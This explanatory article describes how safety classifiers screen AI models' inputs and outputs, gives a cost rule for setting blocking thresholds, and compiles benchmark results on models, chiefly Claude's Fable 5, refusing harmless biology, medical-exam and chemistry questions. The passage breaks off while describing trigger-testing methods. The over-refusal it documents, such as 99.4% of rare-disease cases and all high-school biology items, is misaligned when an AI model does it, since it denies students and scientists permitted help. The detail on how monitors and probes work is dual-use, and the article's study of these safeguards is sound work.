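Suppose a student asks Claude why ricin stops protein synthesis. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a system in which the question first goes to an input classifier, a language model trained only to judge whether inputs are harmful. The classifier reads the question inside a template that explains this task, then assigns a score to the verdict "harmful". If that score is above the threshold, the main model never receives the question.

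If the question isn't blocked, the main model starts to answer. After every token, an output classifier estimates the probability that the complete answer will be harmful. If that estimate passes the threshold, the system stops the answer there, so a student can lose an explanation halfway through.

Products differ in what they show the student after a filter flags a question. *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, an article about independent tests of Fable 5, reports that Anthropic's filters screened each prompt first and either refused a flagged prompt or passed it to a weaker model. In Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, a separate log recorded the switch but the answer did not mention it, so testers had to search the logs to find out which model they had measured. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 explains that programmers who have not set up a fallback receive a refusal with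 a category for the reason.

When an input filter blocks a question, the block is not evidence of how the main model would have responded, because that model was not involved in the decision.

In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) changed this design. Their exchange classifier first reads the question alone, then reads it together with the answer as the model writes it. Reading both matters because an answer can look harmless by itself but be harmful as a reply to a particular request.

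### Training a classifier from written rules

Anthropic starts with a constitution, a list of rules in ordinary language for which content to allow and which to block. Sharma and colleagues give an example for chemical weapons that allows explanations of high-school chemistry, household chemicals and common medicines, but restricts help with acquiring or purifying controlled chemicals.

The developers then give these rules to a model without refusal training, which writes requests for every category on both lists, along with harmful and harmless answers. Another model removes any accidental refusals. Software makes more examples by rewording, translating and disguising the existing ones. The developers also add ordinary harmless requests collected from contractors rather than customers' conversations.

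The list of permitted content serves the same purpose as the matched harmless examples in refusal training. Sharma and colleagues call the list essential for limiting over-refusal.

The output classifier is harder to train, because each label applies to a whole answer but the classifier has to give a score after every token. For an answer of T tokens, the training software minimises:

total loss = λ × (error in predicting the text) + (sum of the errors in predicting the label after tokens 1, 2, ..., T)

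The weight λ controls how much the classifier is also trained to predict ordinary text, which helps keep training stable. The system can't reverse a decision to stop an answer, so the researchers gradually replaced the score at each token with the highest score so far, which matches how the filter works in use.

One mistaken high score is therefore enough to end a good answer, and a long answer has many chances to produce one. If each of 500 tokens had an independent 0.01% chance of a false alarm, the system would cut off about 5% of harmless answers. This calculation overstates a real problem, because scores for neighbouring tokens are not independent.

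Cunningham and colleagues reduced it with a different kind of classifier, a linear probe. A probe does not read the text itself. It uses the activations, the numbers that the main model computes internally while it processes the text:

probability of harm = σ(w · activations + b)

Training sets the weights w and the constant b, and σ turns the result into a number between 0 and 1. The probe needs almost no extra compute because the main model has already computed the activations. During training, the researchers averaged the score (before applying σ) over a window of neighbouring tokens, so that one misleadingly high token score would not mark a whole answer as harmful. A word like "toxin" should then matter less unless the text around it also looks harmful.

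Classifiers can also react to text unrelated to biology. Sharma and colleagues trained theirs to block attempts to set up coded communication. Git commit hashes, the random-looking strings that programmers use to label versions of their code, look like ciphers, and Anthropic warns users of Sonnet 4.5 that its filters may react to them.

### How often the published systems blocked people

Early filters blocked far too much. The first prototype refused about 44% of traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, because its developers prioritized resistance to attack above all else. Later versions blocked much less.

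| System | Weapons covered | Effect on Claude traffic |
|---|---|---:|
| Prototype, Sharma and colleagues | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | about 44% refused |
| Improved version, Sharma and colleagues | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | about 1.74% false positives |
| Chemical weapons version, Sharma and colleagues | Chemical | 0.38 percentage points more refusals |
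| Final system, Cunningham and colleagues | Chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear | 0.05% flagged |

Sharma and colleagues achieved their reduction by greatly expanding the list of permitted content, resetting the thresholds and using more varied training examples. The chemical weapons version still blocked over 95% of a set of disguised harmful requests, compared with 14% for the model without filters.

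The further drop to 0.05% came with a cascade, in which a classifier that needs little computing checks everything and passes suspicious exchanges to a more accurate one. In an early version, about 10% of traffic went to the second stage. The first stage can be oversensitive because a false alarm uses only a little more computing time and the student doesn't notice. In the final system, the probe is the first stage, and the second combines a probe with a separate classifier. Cunningham and colleagues measured the 0.05% by running the system on real traffic without letting it block anything.

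A better classifier can reduce both kinds of mistake. When Cunningham and colleagues set the older design and the exchange classifier to each refuse 0.1% of WildChat, a collection of real chatbot conversations, the exchange classifier had about half as many serious failures per attempted attack. The strong link between caution and over-refusal that Cui and colleagues found across models in *OR-Bench* is therefore not a fixed limit.

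Even when the average rate of wrongful blocks is low, the rate for biology and chemistry students can be much higher. For example, if 2% of conversations concerned biology or chemistry and all the wrongful blocks fell on them, an overall rate of 0.38% would mean that the filter wrongly blocked 19% of those conversations. The 2% is invented, but Sharma and colleagues found that false positives rose more noticeably on chemistry questions than on traffic as a whole.

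### When blocking is worth the cost

A developer who sets a threshold has to weigh two possible mistakes. Let B be the cost of blocking a harmless request, M the cost of missing a harmful one, and p the probability that a particular request is harmful. If correct decisions cost nothing, the expected costs are:

cost of blocking = (1 − p) × B

cost of answering = p × M

Blocking is better when p × M is greater than (1 − p) × B. Rearranged, the rule is to block when:

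p > B / (B + M)

If letting a harmful request through is as bad as blocking a harmless one, the filter should block requests that are more likely than not to be harmful. If it is 99 times as bad, the filter should block any request with more than a 1% chance of being harmful. If it is a million times as bad, that threshold falls to about one in a million, and the filter should block even requests that are almost certainly harmless.

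This rule can justify blocking a whole subject. Suppose that one biology question in 100,000 is harmful, and that a filter can recognise biology but nothing more specific. Every biology question then has a p of 0.001%, and the rule is to block them all if M is more than 99,999 times B. A ratio that high isn't absurd if a miss could contribute to an epidemic.

M is the extra damage to expect from answering a particular request, not the total damage an attack would do. A textbook explanation of ricin gives an attacker almost no help, so M is close to zero and the threshold for blocking it should be high. A developer who uses one value of M for all of biology treats an explanation of the ribosome like expert help with a weapon.

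Sending blocked questions to a weaker fallback model lowers B, the harm of blocking a harmless question, because the student gets a slightly weaker answer instead of none. M, the harm of letting a dangerous request through, becomes the extra damage that the stronger model's answer could do beyond the weaker one's. A developer with a good fallback can therefore reasonably block more advanced requests, but it still has no reason to block textbook questions, since both models would give much the same explanation.

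In practice, developers rarely write down B and M. Sharma and colleagues set limits on false positives and then chose the thresholds that caught the largest number of disguised harmful requests. The filters could add at most 0.5 percentage points to the false-positive rate on longer WildChat conversations and 5 points on *OR-Bench*, and the rate on single WildChat questions could be at most 5%. Setting such limits still requires a judgement about how many wrongful blocks are acceptable, but it doesn't require a figure for how bad a catastrophe would be.

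### Why most blocked questions are harmless

Suppose people ask 1,000,000 biology questions, 10 of them harmful, and a filter catches 95% of the harmful ones. The table compares a false-positive rate of 5% with one of 0.75%, which is 85% lower. All these figures are illustrative.

| | 5% false positives | 0.75% false positives |
|---|---:|---:|
| Harmful questions blocked (average) | 9.5 | 9.5 |
| Harmful questions missed (average) | 0.5 | 0.5 |
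| Harmless questions blocked | about 50,000 | about 7,500 |
| Harmless blocks for each harmful one | about 5,260 | about 790 |

Even with the better filter, more than 99.8% of blocked questions are harmless. For half of the blocked questions to be harmful, the false-positive rate would have to fall to about 0.001%, roughly a fiftieth of the best rate that Cunningham and colleagues report for general traffic. No currently foreseeable improvement would make a block good evidence that a question was dangerous.

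At the 5% rate, the filter is still worth having if stopping one harmful answer prevents more damage than about 5,260 wrongful blocks cause.

The second column is also based on the assumption that the narrower filter catches as many harmful questions as the broader one, so wrongly blocking 42,500 fewer people would not reduce safety. If the narrower filter missed one more harmful question on average, the change would be worthwhile only if that miss did less damage than 42,500 wrongful blocks. Developers therefore have to check what a narrower filter still catches, as well as how many complaints it prevents.

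### Why Anthropic blocked almost all of biology

Anthropic released Fable 5 on June 9, 2026. It shares an underlying model with Mythos 5, which the company offered only to selected partners, with some of the filters removed. Axios' *Anthropic releases Mythos-level model for general use* (2026) pointed out that, less than three months earlier, Anthropic had thought no existing safeguards were good enough to release such a model to the public.

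Previous Claude models had filters aimed at a narrow set of questions about biological weapons. Fable 5 kept those filters and added a much broader one, which sent most biology and chemistry requests to Opus 4.8. In its launch announcement, Anthropic said it no longer trusted the narrow approach because well-resourced groups might seek help with highly risky research and because models had become better at real scientific work. As an example of this improvement, it described a test from gene therapy research in which the model outperformed specialised protein models without having been trained for the task.

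The *System Card* describes the exercise Anthropic considered its strongest evidence of this kind. Six biologists, each paired with a specialist in using AI, had 16 hours to plan how to protect a crop from a hypothetical disease. Two of the three teams without specialist knowledge of plant disease produced better plans than all three teams that had it. Expert graders estimated that plans like these would take 40 to 95 working days without AI.

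This result is striking but limited evidence of uplift. There were only six teams, they worked on a defence, and no comparison group worked without the model, so the time saved is an estimate. Anthropic concluded that the model did not reach the company's threshold for replacing the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons, but called this a much less clear judgement than for earlier models. It also thought the model could significantly help well-resourced groups.

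Anthropic aimed the broad filter mainly at capable scientific teams, who don't need a chatbot to explain how anthrax toxin enters a cell. The filter also blocked basic questions because Anthropic did not yet have a classifier that could reliably distinguish them from advanced research.

Anthropic later added that skilled attackers can disguise dangerous work as ordinary research, and pointed to a US intelligence assessment that several states probably maintain biological and chemical weapons programmes. It also gave the blood-pressure drug captopril as an example of how similar good and bad uses can look. Captopril came from research on snake venom, in which scientists isolated components that make blood pressure crash. A filter that blocked all work on venom toxins would also block that research.

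### What users met

Anthropic said at launch that the safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions on average. This figure covered every subject and included the filters for cybersecurity and for attempts to copy the model, so it doesn't show what share of harmless biology questions were blocked. If a filter blocks nearly all biology questions, that share must be close to 100%, but the overall figure can still be low because most people use Claude for other things.

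The filter also affected work only loosely connected with biology. In *Fable is not a useful model*, Patro (2026) describes asking Fable 5 for a plan to rewrite salmon in another programming language. Salmon is a widely used program that estimates gene activity from RNA data. The filter immediately flagged the request and offered to send it to Opus 4.8, although earlier Opus models had already helped Patro with several similar rewrites. The request's genetics vocabulary probably triggered the filter, but a single case can't confirm that.

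Patro also recounts that on June 12 the US government placed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, and Anthropic withdrew both models for reasons unrelated to students' questions. After negotiations the government lifted the controls and Fable 5 returned, but users still complained about its biology filter. The Next Web's *‘Access versus catastrophe’* reports that users had harmless requests flagged and that some sessions stopped in the middle of a task. Over-blocking had become a running joke, with one observer saying that Fable 5 "still refuses to answer how babies are made". The joke is not a test result, but it fits Anthropic's own description of the filter.

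### The August update

Anthropic announced a narrower filter on August 7. To build it, the company spent several weeks rewriting the classifier's constitution, the rules used to produce its training data, to describe harmless uses of biology in detail. It also consulted experts inside and outside the company. It then produced new training data from the revised rules, retrained the classifier, and checked that the new version still generally triggered on harmful and dual-use research. Just raising the old classifier's threshold would have let through more harmful requests as well as more harmless ones.

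In Anthropic's testing, this produced the 85% cut in biology-related fallbacks. Dual-use requests in virology, toxicology and molecular design still fell back.

The safety margin Anthropic kept makes sense if the classifier's estimates are uncertain. A request that scores just below the threshold might be more dangerous than it looks, especially if someone has worded it to look innocent. But some students' questions will fall inside the margin, and the filter will block those questions even when it works as Anthropic intended. Better training won't help these students unless Anthropic also moves the boundary.

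Anthropic argues that the original filter was justified because misuse could be catastrophic, waiting for a precise filter would have delayed the model for everyone, and blocked users still got an answer from a capable model. This is a good argument for a temporary filter. The programmers and analysts who make up most of the users got a better model sooner, and a biology student who fell back to Opus 4.8 was not much worse off than before the launch.

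The argument is weaker for products built on Claude without a fallback, where the same filter refused the request outright. It also doesn't support blocking textbook questions in themselves. The update shows that Anthropic could let most of the affected requests through and still be satisfied with what the filter caught, so much of the original blocking probably added little protection. Anthropic could not have been sure of this in June, before it built and tested the narrower classifier.

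### Fable 5.2 and Opus 5.5

Anthropic now regularly puts these filters around its strongest models. Its *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5.1, released in September, again describes extra safeguards for biology, and they remain in Fable 5.2. According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, many biology queries go to a less capable model, Opus 5 in most Claude applications, if the safeguards flag them. Life scientists can apply for adjusted safeguards through a verification programme.

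Opus 5 can take over these questions because it doesn't have the same filter. *Claude Debuts Another Opus* reports that it doesn't pass biology and chemistry questions to another model, because Anthropic considers Opus 5 less dangerous in those fields. The newer Opus 5.5 does pass dual-use biology requests to Opus 5.

In one of Anthropic's tests, on protein design, Opus 5.5 without its safeguards scored 82.6%, while Mythos 5.1, the unrestricted relative of Fable 5.1, scored 79.1%. If M rises with a model's scientific ability, the threshold should fall, and a model sold for everyday work will need filters once applied only to the strongest model. As ordinary models improve, more students will then use a model with a biology filter, so the wording of the filter's list of permitted content will matter more.

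### What OpenAI and Google disclose

OpenAI's help page describes what a block by its biology filter looks like, but not which questions are likely to cause one. The company's *Model Spec* draws a clearer line, but it guides the model's behaviour, and a separate filter might not follow that line exactly.

Google has published more about the engineering in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026), which describes a cascade much like Anthropic's. A probe handles the clear cases and passes uncertain ones to a classifier that needs more computation. Two thresholds mark the uncertain range, and widening it takes more computing time. The researchers trained their probes to avoid false positives on prompts that tend to cause them and on "hard negatives", harmless examples that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. They included both single prompts and longer conversations.

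Training on such examples should help with questions that mention ricin but are only about how it works. The method could apply to any subject, so it doesn't show which biology questions Gemini refuses.

Anthropic has published the most detail of the three companies, including the mistakes its early systems made. But its headline figures mostly describe all traffic or the size of a reduction, and neither shows how likely a filter is to block an ordinary coursework question. Measuring that would require putting such questions to the models and counting how many are blocked.

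## How often models refuse exam and coursework questions

In 2026, several groups gave AI models exam questions and other harmless biology questions and counted the refusals. Most models answered nearly all of them, and the main exceptions were Anthropic's. Several Claude models refused between a tenth and a quarter of one set of harmless biology questions. In its first two months, Fable 5 blocked anywhere from none to almost all of the questions on a test, depending on the subject. Nobody seems to have published comparable figures for the newest models.

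### Most models answer nearly everything

Models rarely refuse ordinary medical questions. *HealMed* (2026) collected answers to open-ended medical questions from four OpenAI and Google models, with 400 answers per model in each of nine languages. GPT-5.4 refused in about 2 of its 3,600 answers (0.06%), and Gemini 3 Flash never refused. The older GPT-4o had the highest rate, 0.44%, mostly because of refusals in Swahili and Zulu. These figures include only replies that declined outright and gave no information, so they exclude vague or evasive answers.

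*BioTIER* (Marshall, Medeiros and colleagues, 2026) covers subjects closer to those that worry developers. It describes 542 questions that 15 experts with PhDs wrote by hand for SecureBio, a biosecurity research organisation. The experts sorted the questions into three sets according to who should get an answer.

| Set | Questions | Who should get an answer |
|---|---:|---|
| Catastrophe Avoidance | 249 | No ordinary user |
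| Biomedical dual-use research of concern | 149 | Verified scientists only |
| Related Biology | 144 | Everyone |

The Related Biology set measures over-refusal with six questions on each of 24 themes. Fourteen themes are ordinary biology, such as immunology and parasitology. The other ten contain 60 close-to-boundary questions, which are harmless, general questions about dangerous subjects. One example is how to tell antibodies produced by a vaccine from those produced by an infection.

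Between April and June 2026, Marshall and colleagues asked each of 52 models from ten developers every question ten times. They counted a reply as a refusal if the developer's system reported a block, or if at least two of three AI models judged that the reply lacked what the user had asked for. Replies with only general remarks about the subject therefore counted as refusals, but full answers with a warning did not.

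Most models answered more than 98% of the Related Biology questions. A few, including OpenAI's o3 and xAI's Grok 4.20, answered 95% to 98%. Claude Sonnet 4.6 answered 76.3%, Claude Opus 4.7 answered 78.7%, and other Claude models with strong safeguards answered 86% to 89%.

The Claude models with the most wrongful refusals also refused dangerous questions most often. Sonnet 4.6 refused 96.4% of the questions in the other two sets, more than any other model. DeepSeek-V3.1, one of the models that answered almost every harmless question, refused only 5.6% of the dangerous ones.

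But a model can become much stricter about dangerous questions without refusing many more harmless ones. Marshall and colleagues retested four of the models on July 2. Gemini 3.1 Pro's refusal rate on dangerous questions had risen from 45.5% to 73.5% since May, while its rate on harmless ones had changed by no more than about two percentage points. Almost all of its refusals in July came from a filter around the model, compared with none in May, so Google had evidently added one.

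This is good evidence that developers can avoid some of the trade-off. It doesn't show that Google could match Claude's safeguards with as little effect on harmless questions, because Gemini still refused far fewer dangerous questions than Claude Opus 4.8, which refused 95%. The last few dangerous questions may be the hardest to tell apart from harmless ones.

### Which harmless questions Claude refused

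Marshall and colleagues list the themes of the harmless questions that Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.7 refused in at least seven of ten attempts. The table shows the ten close-to-boundary themes separately and combines the rest.

| Theme | Questions | Refused by Sonnet 4.6 | Refused by Opus 4.7 |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Evolution of pathogens | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| How bacteria, fungi and prions live and cause disease | 6 | 3 | 4 |
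| Ethics and policy of secrecy about biological weapons | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| History and diplomacy of biological weapons | 6 | 4 | 1 |
| Laboratory safety and security rules | 6 | 3 | 3 |
| Structure and life cycles of viruses | 6 | 1 | 2 |
| Epidemiology | 6 | 0 | 2 |
| The gene-synthesis industry | 6 | 2 | 1 |
| Symptoms, vaccines and treatments for viral diseases | 6 | 0 | 1 |
| Diagnosis and disease surveillance | 6 | 0 | 0 |
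| All close-to-boundary themes | 60 | 23 | 21 |
| The 14 ordinary biology themes | 84 | 10 | 7 |

Questions close to the boundary make up 42% of the set, but they account for about 70% of Sonnet 4.6's consistent refusals and 75% of Opus 4.7's. Marshall and colleagues conclude that the models are too strict at the edge of dangerous subjects, rather than restrictive about biology in general.

The table mostly supports this, but Sonnet 4.6 consistently refused 12% of the ordinary biology questions and Opus 4.7 refused 8%, while most models refused almost none. Five of Sonnet's ten refusals were in protein engineering and structural biology, which are fairly advanced subjects, but it also refused a question about microbes that don't cause disease.

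Whether a student gets an answer depends heavily on the subject of the course. A nursing student who asks about symptoms or diagnosis would probably get an answer from either Opus 4.7 or Sonnet 4.6. A microbiology student who asks how anthrax toxin works might not, because that question fits best in the category of how bacteria cause disease, where the two models refused half or more of the questions. A history student would have gotten many more answers from Opus 4.7 than from Sonnet 4.6.

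Each theme has only six questions, so one unusual question can change its refusal rate by 17 percentage points. The set has no toxin theme, so it doesn't provide a refusal rate for questions about ricin.

Marshall and colleagues also looked for patterns in which questions each model refused. They used principal component analysis, a statistical method that finds the main ways in which items in a group differ. The largest difference between models, which accounted for 61% of the variation, was how often they refused. The next largest, at 10%, was related to whether a question was practical or conceptual. Claude models refused conceptual questions as well as highly practical ones more often than other developers' models did.

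Refusals correlated with how practical or conceptual a question was, which matters for coursework because most coursework questions ask for an explanation. The evidence is modest, because the correlation was only 0.36, where 1 would be a perfect match, and the analysis combined harmless questions with dangerous ones. A conceptual question about evading disease surveillance, for example, may well deserve a refusal.

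### Fable 5 on medical exams

Marshall and colleagues did not test Fable 5. Okonkwo, Hodgson and colleagues (2026) report the most detailed results for that model in *Capabilities of Claude Fable 5 on Biomedical Challenge Problems*. In July 2026, they gave it eight sets of biomedical questions and compared it with Claude Opus 4.6, Claude Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5. They sent each question once, through the interface that programmers use, and counted refusals separately from wrong answers.

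| Test | What it asks | Questions | Refused by Fable 5 |
|---|---|---:|---:|
| MedQA | US medical licensing exam questions | 1,273 | 17.4% |
| PubMedQA | Yes, no or maybe questions about research summaries | 1,000 | 20.0% |
| MedXpertQA (text) | Specialist medical exam questions | 2,450 | 12.4% |
| RareBench | Diagnosing rare diseases from lists of symptoms | 1,122 | 99.4% |
| MedXpertQA (images) | Specialist exam questions with images | 400 | 8.0% |
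| PathVQA | Questions about images of diseased tissue | 171 | 41.5% |
| VQA-RAD and SLAKE | Questions about medical scans | 429 | 0% |

None of the comparison models refused more than 0.4% of the questions on any of the four text tests. Refusal rates varied more on the image questions in SLAKE, where Opus 4.8 refused 7% and Fable 5 answered them all.

The difficulty of the questions does not explain Fable 5's refusals. On MedQA, it refused or got wrong 258 questions, 215 of which all three other models answered correctly. When Fable 5 answered, it was right 96.6% of the time, slightly more often than any other model. If Okonkwo and colleagues had counted refusals as wrong answers, its score would have been 79.7%, the lowest of the four. Anyone comparing models by exam scores needs to know how the testers treated refusals.

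On MedQA, Fable 5 mostly refused questions from Step 1, the part of the licensing exam closest to coursework. Step 1 mainly tests basic science that students learn before clinical training. It accounted for 92.3% of the 222 questions Fable 5 refused but only 45.1% of the 1,051 it answered. These figures imply that Fable 5 refused about 30% of Step 1 questions and only about 3% of the later, more clinical ones.

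The same pattern appeared in the image version of MedXpertQA, where questions labelled "Basic Science" made up 62.5% of refusals, compared with a baseline share of 13.6%. Okonkwo and colleagues read the refused questions and found that many began by describing a patient but asked about a mechanism, such as the structure of an antibody or how a drug acts on its receptor. They found no such pattern in PathVQA, where Fable 5 refused simple descriptive questions as well as questions about disease processes.

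Anthropic's biology filter is by far the most likely cause of the refusals, because Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked. Okonkwo and colleagues could not tell whether the filter was responsible, and they thought the refused questions looked nothing like the dangerous research that Anthropic had described as its target. However, a 30% refusal rate on Step 1 is well short of "almost all". Perhaps the filter often classed a question as medicine rather than biology if it described a patient.

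None of the 1,945 refused questions fell back to another model, and every reply was labelled as Fable 5's. We would expect this from an app whose makers had not set up a fallback, though Okonkwo and colleagues thought it conflicted with Anthropic's description of the fallback to Opus 4.8.

Some of the refusals probably came from a filter that stopped an answer partway. Of the 305 refusals on the text version of MedXpertQA, 266 contained no text, but the other 39 contained substantial clinical reasoning.

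The large tests give fairly precise refusal rates for those questions, but Okonkwo and colleagues asked each one only once, so they can't tell whether Fable 5 would refuse the same question every time.

### Rare diseases

The refusals on RareBench are the strangest of these results, because the task has nothing to do with weapons. Each case lists a patient's symptoms and asks for ten possible diagnoses. Many of the patients have inherited disorders of metabolism such as phenylketonuria, which is a standard example in genetics courses and which many hospitals screen newborns for. Fable 5 refused 1,115 of the 1,122 cases without writing any text, while the three comparison models refused none.

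Okonkwo and colleagues tested five possible explanations, starting with severity, since many cases mention death in infancy or childhood. They ruled it out because Fable 5 refused all 621 cases with a symptom related to mortality and 98.6% of the 501 without one. Severity can't explain most of the refusals, but it may have had a small effect. All seven cases that Fable 5 did not refuse lacked such a symptom, which would happen by chance less than 1% of the time.

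The wording of the request made some difference, but not much. The original version told the model that it was a clinical decision support system helping a specialist. When the researchers replaced this with a plain request, Fable 5 still refused 1,011 of the 1,115 cases, or 91%.

The number of symptoms did not seem to matter either, but this comparison came from a trial run of 25 cases in which Fable 5 answered only two, far too few to rule out an effect. Fable 5 refused more than 99% of cases whether they were mainly about biological mechanisms or about how the patient appeared to a doctor. The pattern on MedQA, where it answered clinical questions more often than basic science questions, therefore doesn't explain its refusals on RareBench.

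Refusals varied most clearly with the type of disease. Across the four collections of cases in RareBench, Fable 5's refusal rate ranged from 99.7%, in a collection dominated by childhood metabolic disorders, to 48.8%. In the collection with the lowest rate, the cases it answered were mostly autoimmune diseases in adults, such as lupus.

Okonkwo and colleagues report these rates as results for the original wording, but the rates must come from the plain version. The four collections add up to 1,115 cases, and the rates imply 1,011 refusals, which are exactly the totals for the plain version. With the original wording, Fable 5 refused nearly every case in every collection, so the type of disease doesn't explain those refusals. It does help predict which cases Fable 5 still refused after the wording changed.

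Even then, the prediction often fails for individual cases. One collection included three cases of Marfan syndrome, an inherited disorder of connective tissue. Fable 5 answered two and refused the third.

### School and college questions

In June 2026, *Fable 5 Safety-Classifier False-Positive Measurement*, by a pseudonymous author, tested questions more elementary than those in medical exams. The questions came from MMLU, a widely used collection of multiple-choice questions on subjects from school mathematics to law. The study put the first 15 questions in each of eight subjects to Fable 5 and Opus 4.8 through Claude Code. Opus 4.8 answered all 120, while Fable 5's filter blocked 43.

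| Subject | Blocked on Fable 5 | Plausible range for the true rate |
|---|---:|---:|
| High-school biology | 15 of 15 | 78–100% |
| Virology | 11 of 15 | 45–92% |
| College chemistry | 9 of 15 | 32–84% |
| College medicine | 8 of 15 | 27–79% |
| Computer security | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| High-school mathematics | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Philosophy | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |
| Econometrics | 0 of 15 | 0–22% |

The last column gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated here from the counts. If someone drew many random samples of 15 questions, at least 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true rate. The intervals are very wide, so the true rate for college chemistry could be a third, or it could be more than four-fifths. The real uncertainty is even greater because the author took the first 15 questions in each subject instead of choosing at random.

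The author emphasises that the filter blocked high-school biology more often than virology, the subject it was presumably meant to catch. This is weak evidence of a real difference, because a gap of at least four questions would appear about one time in ten even if the filter were equally likely to block a question from either subject.

The test does show that the filter blocked many elementary biology questions in June. The lowest plausible block rate for high-school biology is 78%, and the blocked questions were very harmless. One asked about natural selection in giraffes and another about the electron transport chain, which cells use to release energy from food, and neither mentioned a pathogen or poison.

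Two evaluation companies, Vals AI and Artificial Analysis, saw similar behavior around the same time. According to *Claude's Benchmark Problems*, Vals AI reported that Fable 5 refused nearly 100% of biology questions. Artificial Analysis saw the model fall back to Opus 4.8 on about 8% of a broad mix of tasks, mostly in science. Vals AI also reported nearly 100% refusals on cybersecurity, but there were no blocks in computer security on the MMLU test. The MMLU questions test general concepts, so the cybersecurity filter may react mainly to more practical requests.

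The rate for high-school biology is much higher than the 30% we get for Step 1 of the medical licensing exam. The difference could come from the questions, since most licensing questions describe a patient, or from the date or the use of Claude Code. We can't tell from these two tests which of these explains it.

### Chemistry

There is much less evidence about chemistry. In the MMLU test, the filter blocked questions about infrared spectroscopy, a method for working out the structure of molecules, and about how many phases can exist together in a mixture. Both are standard topics in a first chemistry course and have no particular connection with weapons.

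The best example involving an actual nerve agent comes from *Benchmark for Assessing Olfactory Perception of Large Language Models* (Makri, Minsky and colleagues, 2026), which gave a range of models 1,010 questions about how substances smell. Some asked whether a compound has an odour, and Claude Opus 4.6 refused to answer this about tabun. The older Opus 4.5 and models from other developers did not refuse. The answer can be found in an encyclopedia and is no help to an attacker. The benchmark contains only a few questions of this kind, so it can't provide a refusal rate for chemical weapons.

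Older work gives even less direct evidence of how often models refuse. *Probing the limitations of multimodal language models for chemistry and materials research* (2024) tested four models, including Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-4o, with images from chemistry and materials science. The models were good at recognising laboratory equipment but much worse at judging whether a laboratory was safe. Low accuracy can come from refusals, mistakes or both, but the paper attributes the gap to the more complex reasoning that safety questions require.

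SecureBio's *Measuring Biosecurity Safeguard Effectiveness with BioTIER* mentions plans to extend the benchmark to chemical weapons. Until that extension exists, nobody can say with much confidence how often a model refuses to explain acetylcholinesterase.

### Why some published rates are much higher

Refusal rates have been far higher in other tests, even for models that readily answer exam questions. These tests usually consist of requests for help with professional or laboratory work.

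*Frontier LLMs on biosafety* (2026) claims that GPT-5 refuses 56% of harmless biology questions. The figure comes from 37 requests about routine laboratory work with safe organisms. The testers tried each request once, left out blank replies, and used a single AI model to judge the rest. They also reported that GPT-5 was generally reluctant to give practical laboratory protocols for any organism.

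The 56% figure might reflect a serious problem for a biologist, but it is not a refusal rate for textbook questions and is weak evidence about exams. GPT-5 refused none of the 1,273 MedQA questions that Okonkwo and colleagues gave it, and it answered about 98% or more of the Related Biology questions in BioTIER.

GPT-5.4's refusal rate also varies widely between tests. While testing an unreleased model, SecureBio found that GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus 4 refused 35% to 90% of the questions in two tests of specialist ability in pathology and molecular biology. GPT-5.4 refused only about 2 of 3,600 medical questions in *HealMed*. SecureBio's tests range from general biology to practical troubleshooting with dangerous agents, so at least some of those refusals may be appropriate.

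Refusal rates also vary widely for legitimate research. Wintermute, Watson and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating calibrated refusal and safe usefulness in dual-use biology settings*, gave AI agents 61 harmless analyses adapted from published studies. Across 16 combinations of model and software, refusal rates ranged from 7% to 74%. The same model may refuse a scientist constantly and never refuse a student.

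### Since August 2026

Almost all the figures for Fable 5 date from before August 7, when Anthropic narrowed the filter and reported about 85% fewer biology-related fallbacks. If refusals fell by the same proportion, the MedQA rate would drop from 17.4% to about 2.6%, and the Step 1 rate from about 30% to 4.5%. Both would still be well above the comparison models' rates of 0.4% or less.

These projections are rough because Anthropic measured the reduction across its own products, where the mix of questions differs from an exam's. Virology and toxicology also stayed more restricted, so refusals may have fallen much less there than in cell biology.

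Independent tests of later Claude models show that such changes can be uneven. *GlobeBench* (October 2026) tests whether models can predict how simulated environments behave. Fable 5 refused 80% of the questions and Opus 5 refused 64%, while the newer Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5 each refused about 41%. Nearly all these refusals came from the cybersecurity filter.

*EnigmaForge*, published in September 2026, found the opposite trend with puzzles hidden in stories. Filters blocked 206 of 600 attempts by Fable 5, 585 of 600 by Fable 5.1, and none by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Fable 5.1 did very well in the 14 attempts that got through, so the puzzles were not too hard for it.

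Neither test is about biology, but both are relevant to Anthropic's figures. Anthropic reported that its new safeguards for Fable 5.1 blocked 60% fewer harmless cybersecurity requests than before. Results on *GlobeBench* also improved, but those on *EnigmaForge* became much worse. An average reduction, even if accurate, may therefore not apply to a particular kind of question. The 85% figure for biology could likewise include subjects in which little has changed.

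Nobody seems to have published refusal rates on biology or chemistry exams for Fable 5.2, Opus 5.5, GPT-6.2 Astra or Gemini 4 yet. Earlier results are a poor guide to these models because Anthropic has changed its filters, and Gemini 3.1 Pro's safeguards changed substantially within two months under the same name. SecureBio has launched a public tracker for BioTIER and plans to add new models as they come out, which should help with biology but not yet with chemistry.

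## Whether a name, a topic or a type of task sets off the refusal

Fable 5 refused about 30% of the basic science questions in the US medical licensing exam, but that figure doesn't show what triggered the model or its filter. A question about why ricin stops protein synthesis has at least three features that might matter: it names a poison, it belongs to toxicology, and it asks for an explanation rather than, say, a design for a new protein.

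A name, a topic or a type of task could each be a trigger, meaning a feature that makes a refusal more likely. A name trigger is a particular word, such as "ricin". A topic trigger is a whole subject, such as virology, and it can cause refusals even when a question names nothing dangerous. A task trigger is the kind of help the person requests. If only names mattered, a microbiology student would have questions refused from a few lectures, but a topic trigger could affect the entire course.

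### Changing one feature at a time

To find a trigger, a tester can change one feature of a prompt, keep the rest the same, and see whether the refusal rate changes. For example, the tester could ask how ricin stops protein synthesis, then ask the same about tetracycline, a common antibiotic that blocks the ribosomes of bacteria. Suppose a model refuses the ricin question in 8 of 10 attempts and the tetracycline question in 1 of 10 (these numbers are invented). The name then seems to raise the refusal rate by 70 percentage points:

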